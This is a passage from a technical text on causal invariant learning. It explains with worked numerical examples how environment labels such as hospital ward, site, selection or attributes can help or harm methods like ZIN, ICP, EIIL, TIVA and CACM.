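Suppose that $X_v$ is a fair coin and the label matches it 75% of the time. After the report, the hospital assigns each patient to the chest ward or the general ward, and this choice matches the label 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 patients with $X_v = 1$, we get:

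| Ward | $Y=1$ | $Y=0$ | Share with $Y=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 600 | 50 | 92.3% |
| General | 150 | 200 | 42.9% |
| Both together | 750 | 250 | 75.0% |

The label mechanism is the same for all 1,000 patients. The shares differ because the hospital sorted the patients by the outcome. In the graph, the report is a collider between the signs and the noise, meaning everything else that influences the report. The ward is a descendant of that collider, so conditioning on the ward makes the signs and the noise dependent. In the chest ward, the report disagrees with the signs for 7.7% of patients with $X_v=1$ but 57.1% of those with $X_v=0$.

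To see what ZIN does with this split, add a spurious feature $X_s$ that matches the label 85% of the time, and let the ward $W$ depend on nothing but the label. For a set of features $S$, the penalty is

$$H(Y \mid S) - H(Y \mid S, W) = H(W \mid S) - H(W \mid Y).$$

Both sides measure the information that the label and the ward share once $S$ is known. The last term doesn't involve $S$, and adding a feature to $S$ can only lower $H(W \mid S)$. So the penalty never rises as the model uses more features, whether or not they are causes:

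| Features the model uses | Loss, shared classifier | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.278 |
| $X_v$ | 0.811 | 0.212 |
| $X_s$ | 0.610 | 0.147 |
| Both | 0.511 | 0.124 |

The model with both features has the lowest loss and the lowest penalty, so ZIN selects it at every $\lambda$. Ordinary training would also select it. Given enough data, ICP would reject all four sets and identify no causes.

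### Descent through a spurious feature

The chain from the label to the side variable may be longer and harder to notice. Suppose staff stamp an image "for review" if the report mentions pneumonia, and the archive's scanner uses a high-resolution setting for stamped images. The stamp is visible to the model and matches the label 85% of the time. The setting matches the stamp 90% of the time. Nobody consults the report when choosing the setting, but the setting is still a descendant of the label through the stamp.

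Among images with $X_v=1$, the share with $Y=1$ is now 91.4% at high resolution and 45.8% at low resolution. Among stamped images it is 85% at both settings, because conditioning on the stamp blocks the only path between the label and the setting. The spurious feature therefore looks stable across settings, while the direct cause does not.

ICP does worse here than it did with the ward. It accepts the stamp alone and the stamp together with the signs, but rejects the signs alone and the empty set. The stamp is the only feature in both accepted sets, so ICP reports it as a cause of the label. ICP's guarantee against false causes doesn't apply because it requires the true cause, the signs, to pass the test. ZIN again uses both features at every $\lambda$, since together they give the lowest loss and incur no penalty.

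### Splits computed from the label itself

The extreme case is a side variable that contains the label. Corollary 1 of Lin and colleagues lists three situations in which the preservation condition fails. In each of them, some available split is an injective function, meaning one that never gives two different inputs the same output. The function may take:

- the label $Y$
- the inputs and the label, $X$ and $Y$
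- the position of each example in the dataset

In all three cases the group reveals the label, so $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = 0$, whereas $H(Y \mid X_v)$ is positive unless the causes determine the label completely. Lin and colleagues place EIIL in the third case because it gives every training example its own weight.

Their experiments are less clear-cut than the corollary. In the earlier simulation with map coordinates, ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 58.9% when $Z$ consisted of the inputs and the label. That is well below its accuracy with the coordinates, but more than twice its accuracy with the inputs alone. EIIL, which uses the label to form its groups, did as well as IRM on the coloured digits of CMNIST.

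The preservation condition must hold for every split that the side variable $Z$ allows. If $Z$ contains $Y$, it allows a split by $Y$, which violates the condition. This doesn't imply that every split computed from the label is harmful.

The coloured digits are a counterexample. Let $A$ record whether a digit's colour agrees with its label. Computing $A$ requires the label, so $A$ is a descendant of $Y$. But colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training images whatever the label and the shape are, so $A$ is independent of both, and therefore $Y \perp A \mid X_v$. When we split the images by $A$, 75% of those with $X_v=1$ have $Y=1$ in both groups, while colour is always right in one group and always wrong in the other. The penalty on colour is 0.610 bits, its whole loss, compared with 0.014 bits when we split by the true environments. ZIN then selects the shape once $\lambda$ exceeds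 about 0.6, compared with about 24 for the true environments.

*Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) gives the general form of this result. If the groups depend on whether the spurious feature agrees with the label, a classifier that uses only the spurious feature has the largest possible gap between groups.

The independence depends on colour agreeing with the label at the same rate in both classes. If colour agreed with the label for 95% of the images with $Y=1$ and 75% of those with $Y=0$, the average would still be 85%, but the share of images with $X_v=1$ that have $Y=1$ would be 79.2% in one group and 37.5% in the other. In this example, the penalty is 0.047 bits on the shape and 0.578 bits on colour, so ZIN still selects the shape once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.75.

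The choice of feature to compare with the label matters far more. Let $B$ indicate whether the shape agrees with the label. $B$ is also independent of the label, since the agreement rate is 75% in both classes. But the shape and $B$ together determine the label, so $P(Y=1 \mid X_v=1)$ is 100% in one group and 0% in the other. EIIL probably made this kind of split on MCOLOR.

The merged data don't show which of these agreements to use. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023), which presents another method for inferring environments, states the requirement as a conditional independence and concedes that one can't find suitable environments without knowing the causal structure.

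It is therefore sufficient that $Z$ is not a descendant of $Y$, provided that $X_v$ contains all the direct causes of $Y$ and no common cause is hidden. The requirement itself is $Y \perp Z \mid X_v$, which a descendant can also meet if dependences along different paths cancel. In the coloured digits, the benchmark's designers arranged this cancellation by using the same rate for both classes, but there is rarely a reason to expect it in real metadata.

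### Label balance and falsity exposure

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) studies groups formed from the spurious features, the label or both. It assumes that $X_v$ and $X_s$ are independent given $Y$, as in the coloured digits, and proposes two criteria that such groups must meet.

The label balance criterion requires the ratio between any two labels to be the same in every group:

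$$\frac{P(Y=y \mid g)}{P(Y=y' \mid g)} = \frac{P(Y=y \mid g')}{P(Y=y' \mid g')}.$$

Their Theorem 4.4 shows that if the groups violate this, no predictor can be both invariant and free of spurious features. A predictor is invariant if the label has the same distribution given the prediction in every group, and it is free of spurious features if the prediction is independent of $X_s$ given $Y$. To prove the theorem, suppose a predictor $f$ satisfies both conditions. Because $f$ is free of spurious features, it has the same distribution given $Y$ in every group. Invariance and Bayes' rule then imply that $P(Y=y \mid g)/P(Y=y \mid g')$ equals $P(f \mid g)/P(f \mid g')$ for every $y$. The right side doesn't depend on $y$, so the label ratios must match.

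In this setting, label balance amounts to the preservation condition. Since the groups depend only on $X_s$ and $Y$, they carry no information about $X_v$ once the label is known, and

$$\frac{P(y \mid x_v, g)}{P(y' \mid x_v, g)} = \frac{P(x_v \mid y)}{P(x_v \mid y')} \cdot \frac{P(y \mid g)}{P(y' \mid g)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the same in all groups, so the left side is stable exactly when the label ratio is. The split by colour agreement has a label ratio of 1 in both groups. The equation also holds for the two wards, but their label ratios are 4 and 0.25, so the odds for a patient with $X_v=1$ were 12 to 1 in one and 3 to 4 in the other.

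Imbalance of this size also occurs in practice. MNLI consists of sentence pairs that people labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, and models trained on it often rely on how many words the sentences share. When Chen and colleagues used EIIL's inference step to split MNLI into two groups, the ratio of label 0 to label 1 was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. If their assumption holds for MNLI, the odds of label 0 for a pair with the same meaning are about 17 times as high in the first group as in the second, almost the same factor as between the two wards.

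They weight each example by $P(Y=y)/P(Y=y \mid g)$, which gives all groups the same label shares. This works for the wards, since the share with $Y=1$ among patients with $X_v=1$ becomes 75% in both. But the spurious feature then also matches the label 85% of the time in both wards, so the split no longer does harm but can't help identify the spurious feature either.

Weighting groups to equalize their label shares can also do harm if the groups come from a valid recorded environment. Suppose $X_v=1$ for 80% of patients at one hospital and 20% at another, and the label matches $X_v$ 75% of the time at each. The label shares rightly differ because the patients do. Weighting them to be equal changes the share with $Y=1$ among patients with $X_v=1$ from 75% at both hospitals to 61.8% at the first and 84.8% at the second. Label balance is therefore a requirement for groups built from spurious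 features and labels, but not for environments in general.

Let $h(X_s)$ be any function of the spurious features. The falsity exposure criterion requires that if $h(X_s)$ has the same relation to the label in every group of the split, it carries no information about the label. If it does carry information, then by Theorem 4.2 the best predictor under the invariance constraint is $P(Y \mid X_v, h(X_s))$, which fails when the relation between $X_s$ and $Y$ shifts.

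A split by agreement can violate this criterion when there are two spurious features. Chen and colleagues built a digit dataset with two such features, digit colour and the position of a small black patch. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and the patch 70%, independently given the label. Since colour is the better predictor, the majority group in an EIIL-style split contains the images where colour agrees with the label. The patch agrees with the label 70% of the time in both groups, so the split gives an invariant learner no basis for dropping it. They prove this for any two such features of unequal strength (Proposition 4.5).

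Their own method, SCILL, instead forms groups in which a reference model's output no longer predicts the label. It compares the reference model's outputs for examples with different labels within a group, splits the group at the median if a $t$-statistic exceeds 10, and repeats this on the parts. It then applies the weights. If the reference model uses only spurious features and uses them as well as possible, the best model under this objective uses no spurious features (Theorem 5.1).

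The digits make it possible to break one criterion at a time. In the test images, neither colour nor patch is related to the label, and a model that used only the shape perfectly would reach 75%:

| Groups formed from the true spurious features | Label balance | Falsity exposure | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of colour and label | Yes | No | 63.9% |
| SCILL | Yes | Yes | 70.2% |
| SCILL with deliberately wrong weights | No | Yes | 59.4% |

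Ordinary training reached 54.5%. All four results come from settings chosen with data from the test distribution. When Chen and colleagues instead used data from the training groups to choose the settings, SCILL stayed at 70.9%, but the split by colour agreement fell to 50.7%, no better than guessing.

The evidence from language data is weaker. On HANS, a test set in which shared words no longer indicate the label, SCILL reached 69.8% and EIIL 65.4%. Adding the weights to EIIL didn't help, and removing them from SCILL lowered its score to 65.6%. But two older methods that use the same reference model without groups reached about 69%, so it is hard to tell whether satisfying both criteria helps more than other ways of using that model.

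### Choosing attributes that are independent of the label

A practitioner without a causal graph might look for side variables that are statistically independent of the label. *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduces TIVA, a method based on this idea. TIVA searches the model's inputs for attributes $u(X)$ with $u(X) \perp Y$ and uses them as ZIN uses $Z$.

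Lemma 1 in the TIVA paper justifies choosing attributes that are independent of $Y$ when the distribution is faithful. In such a distribution, every descendant of $Y$ depends on $Y$, so an attribute independent of $Y$ can't be a descendant. The local Markov property then gives $Y \perp u(X) \mid X_v$. This criterion is useful because one can check independence from the label without knowing which features are invariant. To identify the invariant features, TIVA also requires that the relation between each spurious feature and the label vary with the chosen attributes.

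The indicator $B$, which records whether the shape agrees with the label, passes the test of independence from the label but is about the worst split possible. A hospital database could contain a similar variable, such as a flag for reports that contradict an automatic reading of the signs. Lemma 1 needs the faithfulness assumption to exclude such variables, because the independence test won't detect them.

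The test also excludes many good variables. The hospital variable would fail it whenever pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at another, although the preservation condition allows such a difference if differences in the signs account for it.

For tabular data, TIVA first trains a model with a gate on each input that opens if the input helps to predict the label. It then inverts the gates to keep the inputs whose gates were closed. This is only an approximate test of independence from the label, because a gate can also close when an input duplicates another one. For images, TIVA learns two codes that together must reconstruct the input, and trains one of them so that a second network can't predict the label from it. In both versions, another network uses the selected attributes to divide the data into groups that maximise the invariance penalty, and the final model trains on those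 groups.

TIVA's results against ZIN are mixed. In the simulation that Lin and colleagues ran with a time index, TIVA received the index among its inputs. Its worst-case accuracy was 79.6%, about six points below that of ZIN, which was set to use time. When the spurious feature's relation to the label changed less over time and the label was noisier, TIVA's accuracy fell to 34.8% and ZIN's to 64.7%. On photographs of faces, where the task was to detect smiles and gender was the spurious feature, accuracy in the worst test environment was 60.3% for the version with two codes, 45.7% for the version with gates, 47.6% for ordinary training, and 67.3% for ZIN with seven human annotations. TIVA did better than ZIN on house prices and land cover, perhaps because it could draw on more attributes than those Lin and colleagues picked by hand.

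Other methods train for this independence instead of looking for it in the data. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) adds a loss that keeps the inferred environments independent of the label, so that the groups don't reproduce the label classes. *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) clusters the data into environments and trains for independence between label and environment given the features it treats as stable. It combines the stable part of one graph with the environmental parts of others and encourages the predictions to stay the same. This makes the model's predictions insensitive to the inferred environment, but it can't make the real label independent of that environment. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) assumes an invariant relation only to motivate the search for diverse environments,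 and its theoretical guarantees don't depend on that assumption.

*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* uses a check that one can run on any candidate variable. It trains an ordinary model on the inputs, takes the model's predictions $\hat Y$, and computes $I(E;Y) - I(E;\hat Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A difference near zero is supposed to indicate that the association between environment and label runs through the inputs. For the ward, a model that is right 85% of the time by using $X_s$ leaves a difference of 0.147 bits, which is a useful warning. But if a spurious feature let the model be right 99% of the time, with errors equally common in both classes, the difference would shrink to 0.012 bits, even though the ward would still be a consequence of the label and the relation between $X_v$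 and $Y$ would still differ between wards.

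## Common causes and selective data collection

A side variable can precede the label and still be a bad environment label. The argument that non-descendants are safe relies on the local Markov property, which requires the graph to include every common cause. Many researchers address this by requiring environments to be exogenous. Exogeneity combines two separate requirements, and a variable can meet both and still violate the preservation condition, or satisfy the condition while meeting only one.

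### What "exogenous" requires

*Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016) states the two requirements separately. Its framework pools data from several contexts, adds the context as an extra column, and searches for one causal graph of the whole table. The context corresponds to $Z$ here, and the system variables correspond to the inputs and the label. Assumption 1, exogeneity, is that no system variable causes the context. Assumption 2, randomized context, is that the context and the system variables have no hidden common cause.

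Exogeneity is often easy to defend, for example when the context is age or an intervention made before any measurements. It fails if a doctor chooses a treatment after an examination and the system variables include the results of that examination. Randomized context is harder to defend without an experiment. In a study of human immune cells that Mooij and colleagues discuss, the experimenters stirred the liquid before dividing the cells into batches, so no property of a cell could influence its batch. Methods that search for causal graphs commonly make both assumptions. For example, the method in *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024) searches only graphs with no arrows from system variables to environments.

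Neither assumption rules out an arrow from $Z$ to the label. If a health service assigned reporting rules to hospitals by lottery, the hospital would satisfy both assumptions and still change the label mechanism. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) excludes this with a further assumption called modularity, under which environments may change the label's causes but not the function that produces the label or the distribution of its noise.

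The table compares the two assumptions with the preservation condition, $Y \perp Z \mid X_v$. In every row, $X_v$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $X_s$, and the label matches $X_v$ 75% of the time overall. $U$ is an unrecorded variable. The $Z \to Y$ row repeats the example of the two sites with different label mechanisms, and the $Y \to Z$ row repeats the example of the two wards.

| Arrows at $Z$ | Exogeneity | Randomized context | Share with $Y=1$ when $X_v=1$, for the two values of $Z$ | Preservation |
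|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Z \to X_v$ | Yes | Yes | 75% and 75% | Yes |
| $Z \to Y$ | Yes | Yes | 90% and 60% | No |
| $Z \leftarrow U \to X_v$ | Yes | No | 75% and 75% | Yes |
| $Z \leftarrow U \to X_s$ | Yes | No | 75% and 75% | Yes |
| $Z \leftarrow U \to Y$ | Yes | No | 84% and 66% | No |
| $X_v \to Z$ | No | Yes | 75% and 75% | Yes |
| $Y \to Z$ | No | Yes | 92.3% and 42.9% | No |

### Hidden common causes

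Suppose that patients come from two districts, one of them heavily polluted, and that nobody recorded the district. Pollution makes people ill, and the district also determines which hospital is nearest, so the graph is hospital ← district → signs → label. Half of the patients live in the polluted district. Of these, 80% have signs of pneumonia and 80% go to hospital A, while both figures are 20% for the other district. Then 68% of patients at hospital A have the signs, compared with 32% at hospital B, and reports mention pneumonia for 59% of patients at A and 41% at B. But the only path from hospital to label runs through the signs, and conditioning on the signs blocks it. Among patients with the signs, reports mention pneumonia for 75% at both hospitals.

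A hidden common cause of $Z$ and the spurious feature is also harmless. Suppose $Z$ is the image's file format, and the scanner's age affects both the format and the style of the marker. The marker is a collider on the path format ← scanner age → marker ← label, so the path is closed as long as nobody holds the marker fixed or selects images by it. Splitting by format can even help reveal that the marker is unreliable, although the format doesn't affect the image. If the marker matches the label 95% of the time on new scanners and 75% on old ones, and each format comes from the corresponding kind of scanner 90% of the time, the marker matches the label in 93% of images in one format and 77% in the other.

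The harmful case is a hidden common cause of $Z$ and the label. Suppose half of the patients have had pneumonia before, and their referral letters include this history. Radiologists who read the letters report pneumonia for 90% of patients with the signs and a history, and for 60% of those with the signs but no history. Of the patients with a history, 80% attend a lung clinic, compared with 20% of the others. The clinic does not influence the report, but the path clinic ← history → label is open when we fix the signs. Among patients with the signs, the share of positive reports is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 84\%$ at the lung clinic and 66% elsewhere. As with the patients' earlier images, the remedy is to record the history and give it to the model as an input.

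Even a randomized $Z$ can fail as an environment label if $X_v$ and $Y$ have a hidden common cause $W$. In the graph $Z \to X_v \leftarrow W \to Y$, the invariant feature $X_v$ is a collider, so conditioning on it connects $Z$ to $Y$. Selective data collection can produce the same pattern, as an example below shows.

Mooij and colleagues warn about the subtler mistake of treating a context column as if it described everything that differed between contexts. In their example, an experimenter tosses a coin for each plant and gives one group sugar dissolved in water and the other group nothing. An analyst who sees only the sugar column and makes both assumptions will conclude that sugar makes plants grow. The assignment was random, but the plants that got sugar also got water, which the column doesn't record. The immune-cell study could have a similar problem if different lab assistants handled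 different batches. When a column is used only to define environments, its name matters less, because the sugar column and the coin produce the same two groups. It matters more whether anything that differs between the groups, including the water, affects the label except through $X_v$.

### When the model sees the invariant features imperfectly

The district example assumes that the model identifies without error which patients have the signs. Suppose instead that a network detects them with 90% accuracy at both hospitals. Of the patients in whom it detects signs, 95.0% have them at hospital A and 80.9% at hospital B, because the signs are more common at A. The share of positive reports among these patients is then 72.5% at A and 65.4% at B, a difference of about 7 percentage points, even though the label mechanism is the same at both hospitals.

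Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, analyse this effect for representations learned from health records. Their worked example has a gap of 9.6 points between sites even though the biological mechanism is the same. For a binary underlying patient state, they show that the effect occurs exactly when the mix of patients differs between sites, the representation loses information about the state, and the state affects the outcome. All three are likely in hospital data. A common cause of hospital and signs can therefore make a learned approximation of $X_v$ look unstable, even though it is harmless to the true $X_v$. Any other link between $Z$ and $X_v$, including a direct effect, can do the same. In the data, the resulting gap looks the same as a real difference in mechanism.

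Better measurement can resolve the ambiguity. Shahin and colleagues prove that one can establish whether the mechanism is the same if every patient at every site receives the same test and that test captures the relevant state exactly. For a binary state, two imperfect tests with independent errors are enough if the sites have different patients.

### Variables that the inputs cause

Suppose the model receives the patient's temperature along with the image, and radiologists take fever into account. Patients with a fever usually go to a separate clinic. The clinic is an effect of a system variable, so it isn't exogenous. But if only fever and chance determine which clinic a patient goes to, then clinic ← fever → label is a fork, and fixing the temperature blocks it. For example, let $X_v$ stand for fever, and suppose 90% of patients with a fever and 10% of the others go to the fever clinic.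 Reports mention pneumonia for 70% of the fever clinic's patients and 30% of the rest. Among patients with a fever, the share is 75% whether or not they go to the fever clinic.

This depends on how staff actually assign patients to clinics. If a nurse also sends breathless patients to the fever clinic and tells the radiologist about the breathlessness, but the model doesn't receive that information, breathlessness is a hidden common cause of clinic and label. Satisfying the preservation condition only means that the split does not harm $X_v$. If the clinics differ only in their patients' temperatures, comparing them gives no basis for dropping the marker from a model that already uses temperature.

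*Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (Günther, Popescu et al., 2024) studies context variables that depend on the system, using soil moisture as its main example. Soil moisture is influenced by precipitation and by latent heat flux, the heat that evaporating water carries away from the ground. It also changes how the variables interact, because the feedback between heat flux and moisture exists only in dry soil. A researcher who analyses dry periods separately conditions on a collider and finds a correlation between precipitation and heat flux that reflects no causal link. Pooling all the data avoids this but doesn't show which relations exist only in dry soil.

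For each independence test, their method uses data from a single context if the conditioning set includes the context, and pooled data otherwise. This works because changes in mechanism appear among the effects of the context, while false correlations appear among its causes. In simulations, the method found fewer false links than separate analyses of each context, but it had trouble clearly beating pooled analysis without prior information about the context's neighbours in the graph. Its guarantees do not cover cases with hidden common causes. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) notes that work on such contexts has covered only cases where the context is known or is well approximated by a known function of observed variables.

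A context variable must meet stricter conditions for causal graph search than for invariant learning. A false correlation between two inputs adds a wrong edge to the graph, but it does not change $P(Y \mid X_v)$ if the context depends only on inputs that are not effects of the label. But if the label were the heat flux, soil moisture would be an effect of it and therefore a bad choice.

Another of Günther and colleagues' examples does carry over. A variable $Y$ equals $\max(T, T_0)$ plus noise, so it responds to $T$ only above the threshold $T_0$. The context depends on $T$, and one of the two contexts almost never contains values of $T$ above $T_0$. The preservation condition holds, since the context adds no information about $Y$ once $T$ is known. But a straight line fitted to the low context is flat, while one fitted to the other context slopes upwards, so the linear version of ICP would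 reject $T$, the true cause. If an input determines the groups, each group may cover only part of that input's range, in which case the model has to be flexible enough to describe the whole curve.

### Selection by label

A dataset usually contains only some of the cases that occurred. Let $S=1$ mean that a case was included. If inclusion depends on both the site and the label, $S$ is a collider, and every analysis of the dataset conditions on $S=1$.

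Suppose that sites A and B each have 1,000 patients with $X_v=1$, of whom 750 have a positive label. Site A keeps all its cases. Site B wants to save storage and keeps all positive cases but only a quarter of the negative ones, which leaves 750 positive and 62.5 negative cases on average. The share of positives is still 75% at A but has risen to $750/812.5 = 92.3\%$ at B. Among patients with $X_v=0$ it is 25% at A and 57.1% at B. The site has no effect on anyone's label. In general,

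$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid x_v, z, S=1)}{P(Y=0 \mid x_v, z, S=1)} = \frac{P(Y=1 \mid x_v)}{P(Y=0 \mid x_v)} \cdot \frac{P(S=1 \mid Y=1, z)}{P(S=1 \mid Y=0, z)},$$

provided that inclusion depends only on label and site. The last factor is 1 at site A and 4 at site B.

Suppose a spurious feature $X_s$ matches the label 80% of the time at A and 90% at B before selection, and $X_v$ is a fair coin at both sites. The invariance penalty on $X_v$, which was zero without selection, is 0.052 bits in the selected data, compared with 0.038 on $X_s$. The loss is 0.782 bits when predicting from $X_v$ and 0.623 when predicting from $X_s$. Because $X_s$ has both the lower penalty and the lower loss, no value of $\lambda$ makes ZIN prefer the direct cause, $X_v$.

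The formula also shows that if both sites kept a quarter of their negative cases, the preservation condition would hold in the dataset, because the share of positives would be 92.3% at each. However, the model's predicted odds would be four times too high for patients in general. If sites select cases by $X_v$ alone, the label mechanism stays the same. If the inclusion rates are known, weighting can correct for the selection. For example, counting each of site B's negative cases four times brings its share of positives back to 75%.

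In *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) show that one can draw unrecorded selection as a double-headed arrow, the usual symbol for a hidden common cause. They discuss a study of early COVID-19 deaths in China and Italy that recorded country, age and fatality for infected people. Country and age were associated, though moving someone to another country does not change their age. The association could come from differences in who was alive in each country in early 2020, or from the data including only infected people. If fatality is the label and age is one of its causes, this kind of selection links $Z$ to $X_v$, as the unrecorded district did, and is harmless. Selection by label and site links $Z$ to $Y$, as the unrecorded medical history did.

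The timing of selection matters too. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (Dai, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes an ecologist who studies only fields with pest problems and then plants more shrubs in them. Shrubs attract birds, which eat pests. After the planting, shrubs and pests are associated even among fields with the same number of birds, although shrubs affect pests only through birds.

A simplified version with counts shows why. Take 100 fields with few birds and 100 with many. In each group, 40 fields always have pests, 40 have them only when birds are few, and 20 never do. The ecologist selects only the 120 fields that have pests, 80 with few birds and 40 with many. She then plants shrubs in a random half of each group, and all 60 planted fields then have many birds. Pests remain in the 40 that always have them, or 67%. In the unplanted half, 20 fields have many birds, and all 20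 have pests because only fields with pests were selected. The planting was random and affected pests only through the birds, yet $P(\text{pests} \mid \text{many birds})$ is 67% in one environment and 100% in the other. Selection has made the number of birds and a field's susceptibility dependent, which has the same effect as a hidden common cause of $X_v$ and $Y$.

Versteeg, Zhang and Mooij (2022), in *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias*, also stress that randomization removes hidden common causes but not selection. For example, the fittest cells in a laboratory culture multiply fastest, so gene measurements soon come mostly from cells that survived well. If a context and a variable $Y$ are dependent but become independent given $X$, then $X$ causes $Y$, provided that there is no selection, the context is exogenous and the distribution is faithful. With selection,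 the same pattern can also occur when $Y$ causes $X$ or when neither causes the other. Versteeg et al. searched all the relevant graphs and found that once selection is possible, no pattern of independence tests on three variables can establish a cause, although certain patterns on four variables can.

### Attributes and the constraints they imply

Metadata that violates the preservation condition may still help to train a robust model if it serves another purpose than splitting the data. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider attributes $A$ that affect the input without causing the label, such as the colour of a digit or the background of a photograph. They keep the environment $E$ as a separate variable and distinguish four relations between attribute and label:

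| Relation | Example | What $X_v$ satisfies | If $E$ and $X_v$ are correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | A digit's rotation | $X_v \perp A$ and $X_v \perp A \mid Y$ | $X_v \perp A \mid E$ and $X_v \perp A \mid Y, E$ |
| Causal: the label causes $A$ | A background chosen to suit the bird | $X_v \perp A \mid Y$ | $X_v \perp A \mid Y, E$ |
| Confounded: a common cause | The region of a satellite image | $X_v \perp A$ | $X_v \perp A \mid E$ |
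| Selected: inclusion depends on both | Cases kept by label and attribute | $X_v \perp A \mid Y$ | $X_v \perp A \mid Y, E$ |

The constraints follow from d-separation. If the label causes the attribute, the path is the chain $X_v \to Y \to A$, and conditioning on the label blocks it. If the label and attribute share a common cause $C$, the path is $X_v \to Y \leftarrow C \to A$. The label is a collider on this path, so the path is blocked unless we condition on the label. Conditioning on the label is therefore necessary when the attribute is causal but wrong when it is confounded.

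The coloured digits show the harm done by the wrong constraint. Colour matches the label 85% of the time, so one colour appears on 67.5% of digits with $X_v=1$ and 32.5% of those with $X_v=0$. A representation independent of colour would therefore have to lose much of its information about shape. Colour and shape are independent among digits with the same label, so requiring independence only within each label avoids this conflict.

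Kaur and colleagues prove that a predictor can't have the same risk under every shift in $P(A \mid Y)$ unless it satisfies the constraints that $X_v$ satisfies. No single constraint is valid for all four relations, so any algorithm with one fixed constraint fails on some dataset (Theorem 3.1), even if there is only one attribute (Corollary 3.2). The constraints are not sufficient, because a model can satisfy all of them and still use a spurious attribute that nobody recorded.

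Under selection, we must also assume that selection leaves $P(Y \mid X_v)$ unchanged. Kaur and colleagues note that this holds if $X_v$ completely determines the label, or if the label noise is independent of whatever drives the selection. Site B, which dropped negative cases, meets neither condition.

Only an independent attribute would generally satisfy the preservation condition if used directly as $Z$. A causal attribute is a descendant of the label, a confounded attribute shares a hidden cause with it, and a selected attribute is linked to it by how the data were collected. Kaur and colleagues formed environments from the attribute in a synthetic dataset with five classes, where the label caused the attribute. Eleven of fifteen existing methods lost accuracy, though several changes were within the error bars. IRM's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 64.1%, and no existing method exceeded 75.0%.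 Their own method, CACM, used the attribute in a constraint and reached 89.3%.

CACM asks the user how each attribute relates to the label and adds the matching penalty to the ordinary training loss. For a causal attribute the penalty is

$$\sum_{e} \sum_{y} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(\phi \mid a_i, y, e),\; P(\phi \mid a_j, y, e)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the model's representation and MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is a distance between distributions. For a confounded attribute, the sum over labels drops out.

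Their main test combined two shifts in handwritten digits. They coloured the digits as in CMNIST and also rotated them, by 15 and 60 degrees in the two training environments and by 90 degrees in the test environment. A perfect shape-based model would again reach 75%. They reported these test accuracies in 2022:

| Method | Colour shift only | Rotation shift only | Both shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
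| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

CACM was the only method above 50% under both shifts, but 54.1% is a modest result for a task with two classes. Unlike the other methods, it also received each training digit's colour as a separate attribute. The settings for all methods were chosen on data from the test distribution. IRM scored 50.0% under the colour shift, well below the 66.4% that Lin and colleagues measured on similar images, so results evidently depend heavily on the set-up.

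When the environment is correlated with $X_v$, as it is when hospitals serve different patients, only the constraints that condition on $E$ remain valid. The correlation does not violate the preservation condition, but several popular methods require the representation to have the same distribution in every environment, and the true $X_v$ does not. Kaur and colleagues saw the effect in photographs of toys, where each environment contained different toys and lighting was a causal attribute. Conditioning on the label alone gave 79.7% accuracy, and conditioning on label and environment gave 85.4%. On the coloured digits, whose environments draw on the same population of shapes, the same two constraints gave similar accuracies of 69.7% and 70.4%. With a constraint that ignored the label, accuracy on the toys fell below 40% as the penalty weight increased.

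The user has to know in advance how the attribute relates to the label, because when the two are correlated, causal, confounded and selected attributes can't be told apart from the data. The type of metadata doesn't determine the relation either. Kaur and colleagues classify the hospital as independent of the label in a set of tumour slides, where hospitals differ in how they stain tissue. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, the hospital alone was a strong predictor of pneumonia. Kaur and colleagues classify the region of a satellite image as confounded because some land uses are over-represented where images are easy to collect, and they argue that nobody chose the images by their labels. If the images had been chosen that way, the region would count as selected, and the correct constraint would condition on the label.

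## The variable must change the spurious association

A side variable must also change how the spurious features relate to the label. A column of random numbers meets every earlier requirement but not this one, so it is useless as an environment label. Suppose a marker matches the label in 85% of all images. If we split the images by whether their random number is even or odd, the marker still matches the label in about 85% of each group, so comparing the groups gives no reason to drop the marker.

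This is the exposure condition, which Lin and colleagues call Condition 2. For every spurious feature $X_s^k$, they require a split $\rho$ of the data by $Z$ and a constant $C>0$ such that

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C .$$

The left side is ZIN's invariance penalty on the feature. Preservation must hold for every split, but exposure need only hold for one split per spurious feature, which can differ between features.

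Proposition 2 in the ZIN paper covers the case where a spurious feature looks stable under every split. Including it with the invariant features then adds no penalty and lowers the loss, because it carries information about the label that they lack. ZIN therefore keeps the spurious feature for any value of $\lambda$. The proof assumes that two features that are each stable under a split are also stable together. This can fail, for example if two features each match the label 85% of the time in both years but make the same mistakes in one year and different mistakes in the other. ZIN would then penalize the pair, but it could still keep one of the two.

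Lin and colleagues produced such a failure in their simulation with map coordinates. The spurious feature matched the label 99.9% of the time in one half of the map and 80% in the other, and only the second coordinate distinguished the halves. ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.2% when $Z$ was the second coordinate, but 16.8% when it was the first, about the same as for ordinary training.

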